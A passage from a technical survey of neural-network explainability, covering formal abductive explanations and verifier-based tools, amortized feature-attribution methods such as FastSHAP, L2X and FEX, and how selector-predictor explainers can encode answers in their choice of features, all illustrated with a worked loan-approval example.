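*Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) notes that one input may have several abductive explanations. If a tool prints only one, a loan officer who sees {I, N} may conclude that the collateral played no part, and a colleague who sees {I, C} may conclude the same about the clean record. It helps to look also for *contrastive explanations*, the minimal sets of features whose change can reverse the decision. Here they are {I} and {C, N}. Every abductive explanation must include at least one feature from each contrastive one, because otherwise the decision could still change. Income therefore appears in both abductive explanations, together with either collateral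 or the clean record.

The procedure also may not find the shortest explanation. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a *minimal* explanation, from which nothing can be removed, and a *minimum* one, which has the fewest features of any explanation. Suppose the bank also approved anyone with a government guarantee, and the applicant had one. The guarantee alone would then be a minimum explanation. But if the procedure dropped the guarantee first, it would still return two features, such as {I, N}, neither of which could be removed.

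### What the proof covers

The proof covers only the relation between the network's inputs and outputs, not how the network computes it. The counting network and the pairing network return the same decisions, so they have the same abductive explanations, and an engineer could not learn from {I, N} or {I, C} that one of them has a hidden layer. A perfect tree would have the same limitation.

A solver does settle whether an explanation is sufficient much more firmly than the deletion tests described earlier, because it considers every value in *D*, while those tests replace missing features with one chosen value or a sample of values. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) used a solver to check explanations from two sampling methods and found that at most 25% were sufficient.

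The explanation depends on the choice of *D*. Suppose every real applicant with collateral also has a steady income. Then the model approves all of them, and collateral alone is sufficient. Without a constraint encoding this connection, the solver allows for applicants with collateral but no income, so the explanation includes income as well. If the user adds the constraint, the explanation shrinks to {C}. The shorter explanation is true of all real applicants, but it doesn't show that the model checks income, so I would not call it an improvement for every reader.

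Numerical features cause a different difficulty because an abductive explanation fixes exact values. If the explanation for an applicant who earns 52,300 a year includes "income = 52,300", the proof does not cover someone who earns 52,301. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) replaces exact values with regions. One of its examples is a condition of the form *x*₁ ≥ 3 and *x*₁ − *x*₂ ≥ 1, which covers infinitely many inputs.

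The two kinds of symbolic tool can be combined by extracting a tree and computing abductive explanations for it, which is far easier than computing them for the original model. However, Boumazouza and colleagues warn that a guarantee obtained from a surrogate need not hold for the original model. For example, if the uncertain leaf of the loan tree that tests only I and C is labelled "approve", the tree approves everyone with a steady income, and the solver correctly proves that {I} is sufficient for the tree. But {I} is not sufficient for the bank's model, which refuses applicants who have nothing but a steady income.

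### Why proofs are expensive

Each time the procedure drops a feature, the solver must search for a counterexample, and for neural networks this search is NP-complete. The running time of every known algorithm for it grows exponentially in the worst case. The procedure needs one search per feature, so a small image of 28 by 28 pixels requires 784 searches.

Finding a minimum explanation is harder still. Checking a proposed counterexample takes only one run of the network, but confirming that a proposed explanation is sufficient means ruling out every counterexample. Barceló and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, placed the problem for multilayer networks in Σ₂ᵖ, a complexity class one level above NP, whereas it is easy for a network with a single unit. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) gives the same classification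 for general networks. Because of this difficulty, most tools compute minimal explanations instead.

The counting network shows why minimum explanations are easy to find for some networks. The applicant scores 4 points and needs 3, so she has one to spare. Income is worth 2 points and the other two features 1 each, so an explanation can leave out collateral or the clean record, but not both, and it can never leave out income. With more features, one would leave out those worth the fewest points first until the spare points ran out, and the result would be a minimum explanation. The pairing network has the same explanations, but one cannot find them from a list of points in this way.

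*Neural additive models* extend this idea by passing each feature through its own small network and adding up the results. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) finds minimum explanations for them with a number of solver queries that, after some preprocessing, grows only logarithmically with the number of features. But *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* proves that the problem returns to its full difficulty once each small network can take several features, even if that number is capped.

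### Explanations within a neighbourhood

For images, recent tools limit how far each pixel outside the explanation may move from its original value, usually by a fixed amount *ε* on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Letting these pixels take any value would take a lot of computation and be unhelpful, since they could then show a different object. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) describes this limit as giving up global validity for a local guarantee. Computing an explanation is then about as hard as deciding whether small changes can alter the prediction, apart from a factor for the number of features. Programs called neural network verifiers can already check for such changes.

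*VeriX* (2022) applies the deletion procedure in this setting, using one verifier query per pixel. Its successor, VeriX+, tries to release groups of pixels together and splits a group in half when that fails.

The meaning of the result depends heavily on *ε*. With *ε* = 0.05, pixels outside the explanation are irrelevant only in the sense that brightening or darkening them by up to 5% of the full range, even all at once, cannot change the prediction. Turning a white pixel black might still change it. If *ε* is small enough, no permitted change affects the prediction and the explanation is empty, so Boumazouza and colleagues averaged their results only over images whose prediction could change.

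The order of the pixels also matters, as the order of collateral and clean record did for the applicant. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) tested several orders on a traffic-sign network with only 20 hidden units. VeriX's order produced explanations of 737 pixels on average, while the best alternative produced 352. Boumazouza and colleagues see this as circular, because choosing a good order requires knowing which pixels are important, which is what the explanation is supposed to identify.

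### How large a network the tools can handle

Verifiers save time by calculating ranges instead of exact values. In a small example by Bassan and colleagues, two of three inputs are fixed and the third may vary between 0 and 1. Calculating the ranges layer by layer gives a score between 46 and 55 for the predicted class and between 15 and 22 for the other. The ranges don't overlap, so the prediction cannot change. If they had overlapped, the prediction could still have been constant, because the calculated ranges can be wider than the true ones.

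Bassan and colleagues use this to explain a smaller network first. They merge units that behave alike and widen the ranges to cover the error. Any set of features that is sufficient for the merged network is also sufficient for the original. When the result for the merged network is inconclusive, they split some of the units again and retry. Average time per explanation fell from 208 to 122 seconds for MNIST handwritten digits, and from about 6.5 to 2.8 hours for traffic signs.

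FAME, the tool by Boumazouza and colleagues, releases many pixels together. Testing them separately and then releasing all that pass would be a mistake, as the applicant's collateral and clean record demonstrate: either can go, but not both. FAME instead calculates an upper limit *c*ⱼ on the damage that each pixel *j* could do, and releases a set *A* of pixels if

Σ *c*ⱼ over all *j* in *A* ≤ the margin by which the predicted class is sure to lead

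This has to hold against every other class. The method applies the counting network's point system to a network that does not actually add up points, so the limits are conservative and some irrelevant pixels remain. On one traffic-sign network, FAME produced explanations of 322 pixels in 7.4 seconds, compared with 338 pixels in 185 seconds for VeriX+. Adding an exact check to guarantee minimality raised FAME's time to 138 seconds and left the average size unchanged. On another traffic-sign network, FAME's final explanations were slightly larger than those of VeriX+, at 333 pixels compared with 313.

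The largest network in these studies is CNN-7, which De Palma and colleagues explained with a tool called FaVeX. It has about 17 million parameters and up to 230,000 non-linear units, the main source of difficulty for a verifier. Their averages show how quickly the cost rises:

| Network | Non-linear units | Images | *ε* | Pixels in explanation | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC-10x2 | 20 | MNIST digits | 0.1 | 71 of 784 | 21 seconds |
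| FC-50x2 | 100 | MNIST digits | 0.2 | 83 of 784 | 48 seconds |
| CNN-3 | up to 24,600 | MNIST digits | 0.25 | 255 of 784 | 10 minutes |
| CNN-7 | up to 230,000 | MNIST digits | 0.25 | 457 of 784 | 74 minutes |
| CNN-7 | up to 230,000 | CIFAR-10 objects | 16/255 | 733 of 1,024 | 109 minutes |

The CNN-7 figures come from only three images per data set, and the network was trained to be easier to verify. A reader also learns rather little from an explanation that contains 58% of a digit's pixels, or 72% of a photograph's.

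Part of the reason is that the verifier often runs out of time. A standard tool then keeps the pixel it was checking, so the explanation is still sufficient but may no longer be minimal. On CNN-7, the standard method took about four hours per digit and never found a counterexample, so it did not show that any pixel in the explanation was necessary. De Palma and colleagues propose labeling such pixels "unknown" and letting them vary during later searches for counterexamples. Of the 457 pixels in the table, their method found counterexamples for 207 and left about 249 unknown.

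The 207 are more informative, but they aren't strictly necessary either. In a nine-feature example by De Palma and colleagues, the standard method proves that feature 8 can vary safely, but the new method finds a counterexample for feature 8 because it also lets an unknown feature vary.

Boumazouza and colleagues also tried ResNet-2B, a compact network with shortcut connections between layers, on CIFAR-10 photographs. Exact methods ran out of time or memory. FAME released only 5.5 pixels on average in a single round, but it released 476 of 1,024 in about 32 minutes when it repeatedly tightened its limits. The paper reports that the complete procedure released an average of 241 pixels across the full data set. The explanations therefore contained between half and three quarters of the image, and they were minimal only relative to FAME's cautious limits.

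One way to reduce computation is to prove a weaker property. In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) argue that the closest competing class for a stop sign may be a harmless "no passing" sign, while the dangerous mistake would be "60 kph". Their tool, ViTaX, ranks pixels by how strongly they push the prediction toward the dangerous class. It then uses binary search to find how many of the top-ranked pixels can change by *ε* without "60 kph" overtaking "stop". The other pixels stay fixed, whereas an abductive explanation fixes the pixels it contains and lets the others vary. The result measures how well the decision withstands that one error, but does not identify a set of pixels that guarantees "stop".

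None of these tools is close to handling a modern language model. De Palma and colleagues worked with feedforward networks built from the simple units that verifiers handle best. They note that the method may need substantial changes for text because words, unlike pixel values, cannot vary by small amounts. For systems that combine a network with symbolic rules, *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2024) divides the work by explaining each component's decisions separately and joining the results, but this requires the system's inputs to be independent of one another.

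## Training a network to score the input features

Feature attributions take less computation than proofs because they come without a guarantee, but the methods that work on any target model are still slow. LIME fits a simple linear model to the target model's outputs around one input, and KernelSHAP is the general-purpose version of SHAP. According to *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018), both need thousands of queries to the target model for each explanation. An amortized explainer can instead reuse what it learned from similar inputs.

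Training a network normally requires examples with the right answers, and nobody has the right explanations. Designers have found several ways around this.

### Selecting features: L2X and INVASE

*Learning to Explain* presents L2X, a method that trains two networks together. The *selector* reads an input and gives each feature a weight, and the *k* features with the largest weights form the explanation. The user chooses *k*. The *predictor* receives only the selected features, with zeros in place of the rest, and learns to reproduce the target model's output. If it succeeds, the selected features presumably contain the information that determined the output, although the predictor can also infer the output from which features were selected.

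In mathematical terms, L2X tries to maximize the *mutual information* between the selected features *X*ₛ and the target model's output *Y*:

MI(*X*ₛ; *Y*) = E[ log *p*(*X*ₛ, *Y*) / (*p*(*X*ₛ) *p*(*Y*)) ]

This quantity is zero if the selected features reveal nothing about the output, and it grows as they reveal more. Chen and colleagues prove that the best selector picks, for each input, the set of features that makes the model's output least surprising to someone who knows only the selected values. The surprise is the logarithm of 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability this person would assign to the output.

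Suppose again that all eight kinds of loan applicant are equally common. For the applicant who has all three features:

| Known features | Share of matching applicants approved | Surprise at the approval |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 3/4 | 0.42 bits |
| Collateral | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Clean record | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Income and collateral | 1 | 0 bits |
| Income and clean record | 1 | 0 bits |
| Collateral and clean record | 1/2 | 1 bit |

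With *k* = 1, the best selector picks income, even though no single feature guarantees the approval. With *k* = 2, it picks income and either of the other two features. These two pairs are the abductive explanations.

Nobody can calculate the probabilities in the middle column for a real model, so the predictor estimates them. An imperfect predictor can only make the selected features look less informative on average than they are, so training raises a lower bound on the mutual information. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that L2X therefore also trains a surrogate of the target model. The interpretation in terms of information holds only if the target model returns correct probabilities for complete inputs and the surrogate does so for partial ones.

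Training by gradients needs smooth steps, but selecting a feature is a yes-or-no choice. L2X therefore adds random noise to the features' weights and replaces the hard choice with a soft one that puts nearly all the weight on one feature. It makes *k* such draws and keeps each feature's largest value across them. After training, it drops the noise and selects the *k* features with the largest weights.

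The network has to select features separately for each input because the output can depend on different features for different inputs. Chen and colleagues built an artificial data set to test this. Either features 2 to 5 or features 6 to 9 determine the output, depending on which of two clusters the first feature belongs to, so no fixed list of four features would be right for both clusters.

INVASE (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) keeps the selector and the predictor but does not fix the number of features. *Is Interpretable Machine Learning Effective at Feature Selection for Neural Learning-to-Rank?* (2024) explains that the selector gives each feature a probability, and a random draw then switches the feature fully on or off. A penalty on the selector's output keeps the selection small. Because gradients cannot pass through the draw, INVASE trains the selector by trying selections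 and making the ones that worked well more probable.

INVASE judges a selection by comparing the predictor with a third network, the baseline, which receives all the features. *Uncertainty-aware INVASE* (2021) expresses this comparison as the predictor's error on the selected features minus the baseline's error on all of them. For the loan applicant, selecting income and collateral works as well as selecting all three features and incurs a smaller penalty. For an applicant without a steady income, the income entry alone is enough.

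In that formula, both errors are measured against the label in the data. If a bank's label records whether the borrower repaid, INVASE will find features that predict repayment, which may not be the ones the bank's model uses. To explain the model, INVASE has to be trained on the model's outputs instead of the labels.

### The Shapley value

SHAP measures how much each feature contributed, which a selected set of features does not show. It uses the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a payoff among the players of a cooperative game. In an explanation, the features are the players, and the payoff *v*(*S*) is the target model's output when only the features in *S* are present.

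For the loan applicant, treat an absent feature as "no" and count approval as 1 and refusal as 0, as in the deletion tests. Start with all three features absent, add them one at a time, and credit the feature that turns refusal into approval. The result depends on the order:

| Order of adding | Feature that brings approval |
|---|---|
| Income, collateral, record | Collateral |
| Income, record, collateral | Record |
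| Collateral, income, record | Income |
| Collateral, record, income | Income |
| Record, income, collateral | Income |
| Record, collateral, income | Income |

The Shapley value is a feature's average credit over all orders. Income receives 4/6 = 2/3, and collateral and the clean record receive 1/6 each. With *d* features, the general formula is

φᵢ = (1/*d*) Σ [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ] / C(*d* − 1, |*S*|)

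The sum runs over all sets *S* that do not contain feature *i*, |*S*| is the number of features in *S*, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*.

Shapley values always add up to the difference between the output with all features and the output with none, which here is 1. A feature that never changes the output always scores zero. Shapley values improve on deleting one feature at a time in that they give some credit to collateral and the clean record, which deletion gave none. However, the two features' scores of 1/6 do not show that either can replace the other, and some researchers object on logical grounds to reading Shapley values as a measure of relevance.

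The computation needed for exact Shapley values grows with the number of sets of features. Three features form eight sets, but the 196 patches of a divided image form about 10⁵⁹. KernelSHAP therefore estimates the values from a sample of sets, separately for each image.

### FastSHAP: learning Shapley values without examples of them

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, train an explainer to output Shapley values without ever calculating one for it to copy. They rely on an older theorem that the Shapley values also solve a least-squares problem. Suppose someone tries to predict *v*(*S*) for every set by adding up the scores of the features in it. The Shapley values are the scores that minimize

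Σ *p*(*S*) [ *v*(*S*) − *v*(∅) − Σ φᵢ over *i* in *S* ]²

provided that all the scores together equal *v*(all) − *v*(∅). The outer sum runs over every set except the empty and the complete one, with weights

*p*(*S*) ∝ (*d* − 1) / ( C(*d*, |*S*|) · |*S*| · (*d* − |*S*|) )

With three features, all six sets have the same weight, so the loan applicant's scores can be found by hand. Call them *a* for income, *b* for collateral and *c* for the record, with *a* + *b* + *c* = 1:

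| Features present | Output | Predicted output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0 | *a* | *a*² |
| Collateral | 0 | *b* | *b*² |
| Record | 0 | *c* | *c*² |
| Income, collateral | 1 | *a* + *b* | (1 − *a* − *b*)² = *c*² |
| Income, record | 1 | *a* + *c* | (1 − *a* − *c*)² = *b*² |
| Collateral, record | 0 | *b* + *c* | (1 − *a*)² |

The errors add up to *a*² + (1 − *a*)² + 2*b*² + 2*c*². For any given *a*, the last two terms are smallest when *b* and *c* both equal (1 − *a*)/2, which makes their sum (1 − *a*)². The total is then *a*² + 2(1 − *a*)², which is smallest when 2*a* = 4(1 − *a*). This gives *a* = 2/3 and *b* = *c* = 1/6, the same three numbers as before.

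Even with the right scores, the errors add up to 2/3, because no three numbers can be added to reproduce "collateral or a clean record". So a builder can't tell from the loss alone how far an explainer's scores are from the true Shapley values.

FastSHAP turns this into a training procedure:

1. Train a surrogate that accepts incomplete inputs. It receives an input with some features replaced by a special mask value and learns to predict what the target model outputs for the complete input.
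2. Draw an input from the data and a random set *S* with probability *p*(*S*).
3. Have the explainer score the features of the complete input.
4. Correct the scores so that they have the required total.
5. Compare the sum of the scores in *S* with the surrogate's output for *S*, adjust the explainer's weights to reduce the squared error, and repeat from step 2.

The explainer's input does not include *S*, so its scores can't vary with the set. Training therefore pushes it toward the scores that work best on average over all sets. Jethani and colleagues prove that with enough data, a large enough network and perfect training, the explainer outputs the exact Shapley values.

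The correction in step 4 calculates the gap between the scores' total and the required total, then adds an equal share of it to each score. Without any condition on the total, the least-squares solution for the applicant is (0.6, 0.1, 0.1), which adds up to 0.8. Adding a third of the missing 0.2 to each score gives 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Jethani and colleagues show that the correction never moves the scores farther from the true Shapley values. On census data, using it during training reduced the average distance between the scores and the true values from 0.050 to 0.023.

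"FastSHAP: Real-Time Shapley Value Estimation" tested the method on four data sets with between 12 and 96 features, drawn from a census, a bank's marketing campaign, company bankruptcies and online news. It measured error against the values KernelSHAP gave once they had settled. On three of the data sets, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 queries per input to match the accuracy of one pass of FastSHAP, and the most efficient sampling method needed 200 to 500. More queries can make a sampling method more accurate, but FastSHAP's error for a given input is fixed once training ends.

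The image experiments used ResNet-50 classifiers and scored a grid of 14 by 14 patches. True Shapley values were out of reach, so Jethani and colleagues used deletion and insertion tests. They ran these on a separate network trained on partly hidden images, which reduces the problem of unfamiliar inputs. On Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten categories, they measured the average accuracy as the highest-scored patches were removed or restored:

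| Method | Accuracy while removing (lower is better) | Accuracy while restoring (higher is better) | Minutes per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.04 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.68 | 0.77 | 1,089.5 |
| KernelSHAP with the surrogate | 0.61 | 0.82 | 586.1 |
| GradCAM | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.30 |

FastSHAP did well on both tests and was by far the fastest, though GradCAM was nearly as good at removal. KernelSHAP with the same surrogate (third row) estimates the same Shapley values as FastSHAP, yet it did better at restoring and worse at removing. If both estimates were accurate, the results would agree, so at least one must be some way from the true values. These tests do not show which.

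### Training on noisy scores

A more obvious approach is to calculate scores with a slow method and train a network to copy them. CoRTX, the amortized explainer mentioned earlier, partly does this. Its inventors recommended high-quality scores, which are slow to compute in large numbers. *Stochastic Amortization* (Covert, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found that quickly computed, inaccurate scores are good enough as long as their errors average out to zero.

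The loan applicant shows why. Suppose the slow method tries only one random order of adding features. Its answer is (1, 0, 0) four times out of six, (0, 1, 0) once and (0, 0, 1) once. Every one of these is wrong, but they average (2/3, 1/6, 1/6). A network trained on squared error does best by predicting the average, so if it meets many similar applicants with different random orders, it will learn the correct scores. In general, when the errors average out to zero,

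expected loss on noisy scores = expected loss on true scores + noise

The noise term does not depend on the network, so the same network minimizes both losses. More noise only slows training or requires more examples. A systematic error, however, changes which network minimizes the loss, so the network will learn the error too.

Covert and colleagues tested this on Imagenette with images divided into 196 patches. They gave each training image one set of noisy scores, made with as few as 512 KernelSHAP samples, and trained a vision transformer to predict them. They measured accuracy against scores computed with a million samples per image. The network's predictions were much more accurate than the noisy scores it was trained on, and about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 samples. Training on scores from SGD-Shapley, an estimator with a systematic error, gave poor results, as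 the theory predicts.

They also compared the two approaches using equal computation. KernelSHAP alone used 2,440 samples per image, while the other approach used 2,257 and used the remaining computation to train a network. The network had the lower error for every data set size they tried, from 250 to 10,000 images. FastSHAP was about equally accurate for the same computation. The gain was smaller for LIME because its scores vary a lot in size from one input to the next.

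Covert and colleagues acknowledge that very noisy scores can make training fail, and that it is hard to know in advance how much computation the training scores need. A builder can check the trained network by running the slow method at length on a few inputs kept out of training and comparing the scores. This comparison measures how well the network approximates the slow method, but not whether the slow method's scores are faithful.

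### Training on the faithfulness tests themselves

If the deletion tests measure what a builder wants, an explainer could learn to do well on them directly. Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, combine this idea with copying:

1. Score each training input with every available method, 14 of them for images and eight for text and tables.
2. Discard near-duplicates, so that a group of similar methods does not dominate.
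3. Grade the remaining explanations on ten faithfulness metrics, and discard any that falls in roughly the bottom 13% to 22% on even one of them.
4. Train a transformer to imitate the explanations that are left.
5. Gradually shift the training toward a second goal. When a random set of features is removed, the sum of their scores should correlate with the drop in the target model's output.

Training with both goals worked better than training with either alone. With a vision transformer that classifies retinal scans, the deletion score (lower is better) was 0.356 for the combined training, 0.463 for imitation alone and 0.830 for correlation alone, where training failed to converge.

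Guo and colleagues prove that scores with the best possible correlation for every collection of removed sets would also be the best on all ten metrics. But the theorem assumes that such scores exist, and for the loan applicant they do not. Removing collateral, the record, or both lowers the output by 0, 0 and 1, and scores correlate perfectly with these drops only if collateral and the record have equal, positive scores. Removing collateral, income, or both lowers it by 0, 1 and 1, and a perfect correlation then requires a score of zero for collateral. Which scores are best therefore depends on which sets are removed, as it did with the infidelity measure. DeepFaith can still find a good compromise, but the theorem does not show that this compromise is the right explanation.

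The experiments covered 12 combinations of data and target model. The data included photographs, retinal scans, film reviews, news articles, and tables of health and sales data. DeepFaith had the best average rank over the ten metrics in all 12, tying for first on the two news tasks. Its average rank ranged from 1.8 on tables to 4.4 on photographs, so other methods often beat it on individual metrics. DeepFaith took 3.1 milliseconds to explain one photograph, compared with 6.0 for GradCAM++ (a refinement of GradCAM) and 68.9 for KernelSHAP.

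This evidence is weaker than it looks. Guo and colleagues used the same ten metrics to filter the training explanations and to grade the results, which gave DeepFaith an advantage over the other methods. They ran KernelSHAP and LIME with only 10 samples, even for images with 196 patches, while Covert and colleagues used 2,440 for the same number of patches. They did not compare DeepFaith with FastSHAP or any other amortized explainer. Their appendix also gives identical figures for a task with retinal scans and a task with photographs, so at least one set must be wrong.

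*Learning for Highly Faithful Explainability*, a paper at the ICLR 2026 conference, describes almost the same design as *DeepFaith*. It reports that its explainer outperformed all earlier methods on every metric, which is a stronger result than the best average rank reported in *DeepFaith*.

### Rewarding an explainer by trial and error

Pan, Moniz and Chawla (2024), in *Fast Explanations via Policy Gradient-Optimized Explainer*, use reinforcement learning instead. Their explainer, FEX, gives each feature a probability of being kept. A random draw then decides which features stay, the target model processes what is left, and the explainer receives a reward:

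reward = target model's output for the kept features / number of features kept

Training uses a *policy gradient* to make selections with above-average rewards more likely. This technique requires only the reward, not access to the target model's internal workings. The final probabilities serve as the scores. FEX can be trained without explanations from another method, which Pan and colleagues present as an advantage over FastSHAP. They describe FastSHAP as relying on scores from SHAP, but this is not quite accurate. FastSHAP adopts SHAP's definition of a good score but learns from the outputs of its surrogate.

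For the loan applicant, keeping all three features gives a reward of 1/3, while keeping income and one other gives 1/2. Keeping income alone, or only the other two, leads to refusal and gives no reward. If the training fully maximized this reward, it would select income and either collateral or the clean record, with probabilities such as (1, 1, 0). However, FEX is meant to approximate the total reward of all selections that contain a given feature, which would be 4/3 for income and 5/6 for each of the others. Pan and colleagues trained for only one pass through the data and added terms that discourage extreme answers, so the actual scores probably fall between the two.

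One of these terms ties the average score for each class to the probability that the target model gives that class. Without this term, the explainer could not separate the evidence for "golden retriever" from the evidence for "Siamese cat" in a picture for which the model gives both classes a substantial probability.

Pan and colleagues explained a vision transformer's predictions on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They masked patches in order of score, once starting from the highest and once from the lowest, and measured the average accuracy each time. RISE, one of their comparison methods, averages the model's outputs over many random masks, while AttLRP uses the attention weights inside a transformer.

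| Method | Highest-scored first (lower is better) | Lowest-scored first (higher is better) | Seconds per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEX, 1.3 million training images | 0.322 | 0.730 | 7.0 |
| FEX, 50,000 training images | 0.357 | 0.689 | 7.0 |
| FastSHAP, 50,000 training images | 0.459 | 0.708 | 11.6 |
| AttLRP | 0.365 | 0.709 | 106.8 |
| RISE, 100 queries | 0.504 | 0.723 | 260.2 |

The first row has the best results on both tests, but there FEX was trained on 26 times as much data as FastSHAP, which Pan and colleagues found too slow to train on the full set. With equal data, FEX did better than FastSHAP when the highest-scored patches were masked first and slightly worse when the lowest-scored patches were masked first. Both tests also ran the original classifier on masked images, so part of each drop may be due to the unfamiliar inputs. On film reviews, FEX did better than RISE,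 GradCAM and AttLRP at finding the words that a language model needed to judge the review.

### Choices for the builder

All these methods have to represent missing features somehow, and the choice affects what the scores mean, so two methods can give different scores that are both correct by their own definitions. If a missing feature counts as "no", the loan applicant's Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. FastSHAP's usual surrogate estimates the model's average output for everyone who shares the known features. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the surrogate outputs 3/8 with no features given and 3/4 given only that she has a steady income. The Shapley values then become 11/24, 1/12 and 1/12, which add up to 5/8 because they account for the rise from the average approval rate of 3/8 to her output of 1.

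A surrogate avoids running the target model on unrealistic inputs with features missing, but it can also give credit to features that the model ignores. In the earlier example, where home ownership exactly matches collateral and the model uses only collateral, a surrogate given only home ownership can infer the collateral. Both features therefore receive the same score, whereas setting absent features to "no" would correctly give home ownership zero. Jethani and colleagues describe the surrogate's scores as reflecting the information in a feature rather than the model's "algebraic" dependence on it. Such scores suit someone who wants to know which facts predict the decision. A fixed replacement value, or an average over values from other inputs, better suits a builder who wants to know what the model computes, although some of the inputs will be unrealistic. FastSHAP was about equally accurate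 with all three options on the marketing data, so speed is no reason to prefer one.

**Choosing a training target.** Shapley values have an exact definition, so a builder can measure an explainer's error by comparing its scores with those from a slow calculation. Training with FastSHAP and training on noisy scores gave similar accuracy for the same amount of computation. Noisy scores are simpler to use if the desired score already has a sampling method whose errors average out. Training on a faithfulness metric or reward doesn't require defining the score in advance, but the metric or reward then becomes the definition. A builder who does this should keep at least one unrelated test, such as whether the explainer finds a planted cause, out of the training.

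**When training pays for itself.** Jethani and colleagues' timings allow a rough calculation. Training FastSHAP took 694 minutes for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 146 minutes for Imagenette. Dividing by the time saved per image gives the number of explanations needed to recover it:

| Alternative to FastSHAP | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | about 1,500 images | about 135 images |
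| GradCAM | about 2 million images | about 560,000 images |

If the training times do not already include the surrogate, the figures for KernelSHAP rise to about 2,300 and 200. FEX took about five hours to train on 1.3 million photographs, and it would save that much time over RISE after about 71,000 explanations. Speed alone rarely justifies training an explainer instead of using a fast gradient method such as GradCAM. The better reasons to train one are that GradCAM needs access to the network's internals and does not estimate Shapley values.

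The count restarts whenever the target model changes. If the bank updates its model but keeps the old explainer, applicants will receive reasons for decisions the previous model would have made.

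## How a feature scorer can pass its test and still mislead

L2X and INVASE train a selector and a predictor together and treat accurate predictions as a sign that the selector has found the right features. However, the predictor can learn from which features the selector chose as well as from their values. The choice alone can reveal the target model's output, so the predictor can be accurate even if the selected values have little to do with the decision.

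### When the selection carries the answer

Suppose the eight kinds of loan applicant are equally common and the selector may show only one feature. Suppose it shows collateral whenever the model approves and the clean record whenever the model refuses. The predictor can then match the model on all eight rows by using which feature is shown and ignoring its value. An applicant with a steady income and a clean record but no collateral would get "collateral: no" as the explanation for her approval.

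A separate predictor that never saw the selector's choices in training has only the value to go on. Given "collateral: yes", it puts the probability of approval at 1/2, because the model approves two of the four applicants who have collateral. Given "collateral: no", the probability is 1/4. The record leads to the same two figures. The table gives the average surprise at the model's decision:

| Feature shown | Predictor trained with the selector | Separate predictor |
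|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 bits | 0.95 bits |
| Collateral if approved, record if refused | 0 bits | 0.91 bits |
| Always income | 0.41 bits | 0.41 bits |

Joint training favors the selection in the second row because the predictor makes no mistakes there. The separate predictor does barely better with that selection than with nothing, and clearly better with income.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proved that the training objective itself rewards a selector for encoding the output in its choice of features. Suppose the inputs fully determine the output, there are at least as many features as possible outputs, and each selected feature incurs a penalty. Then the best-scoring selector never selects more than one feature. If the inputs don't fully determine the output, different selections can encode different probabilities instead.

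### An independent check and a remedy

To detect these codes, Jethani and colleagues introduced EVAL-X, a separate network used to evaluate the selections. Like FastSHAP's surrogate, it learns to predict the output from inputs with randomly hidden features, here each hidden with probability 1/2. Because the hiding is random, the choice of hidden features carries no information about the output, so there is no code to learn. After training, the tester gives EVAL-X the features that the selector chose and measures its accuracy.

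They also proposed a new explainer, REAL-X, which trains its predictor in the same way and its selector to work with that predictor. The predictor never learns from the selector's choices. For comparison, they built BASE-X, which uses REAL-X's optimization method but trains the two networks jointly. On MNIST digits, they picked for each method the setting that selected the fewest pixels while staying within five percentage points of a network that saw the whole image:

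| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X reached 96% accuracy by showing a single pixel. The pixel's value was almost useless for identifying the digit, and guessing among ten digits would be right about 10% of the time. BASE-X signaled some 1s and 7s by selecting few pixels or none. The difference between BASE-X and REAL-X suggests that the separate predictor, not the optimization method, made REAL-X's selections more informative.

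On chest X-rays, where the task was to recognize an enlarged heart, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% with its own predictor to 54.0% with EVAL-X, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections on 50 of the X-rays, REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, compared with 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X. The ranking shows that REAL-X selected regions a doctor would use, which is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness. The EVAL-X results are stronger evidence, although they somewhat favor REAL-X because its predictor is trained the same way as EVAL-X.

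These experiments explained the labels in the data. For the bank's model, EVAL-X, like INVASE, would have to train on the model's decisions instead.

### Hiding the feature that decides which others matter

A selection can also mislead even when every feature it shows is relevant. Suppose another bank approves a secured loan if the applicant has collateral and an unsecured loan if she has a clean record. A selector could show collateral for every secured loan and the record for every unsecured one. The predictor would always be right, but no explanation would include the type of loan, although it affects every decision.

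Jethani and colleagues call such an input a control flow feature. Their example is troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. In patients with chest pain, an abnormal value makes a heart scan the useful predictor of death, while a normal value may make a chest X-ray more useful. If an explanation showed only the scan, the doctor would not learn that the scan mattered because of the troponin result.

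One test compared REAL-X, INVASE and L2X on three artificial data sets with 11 features, where the eleventh determined which of the others affected the output. REAL-X selected the eleventh feature for every input. INVASE selected it for 38% to 47% of inputs, and L2X for 24% to 62%. REAL-X also included more irrelevant features than INVASE, up to 10.7% of its selections compared with 3.1%.

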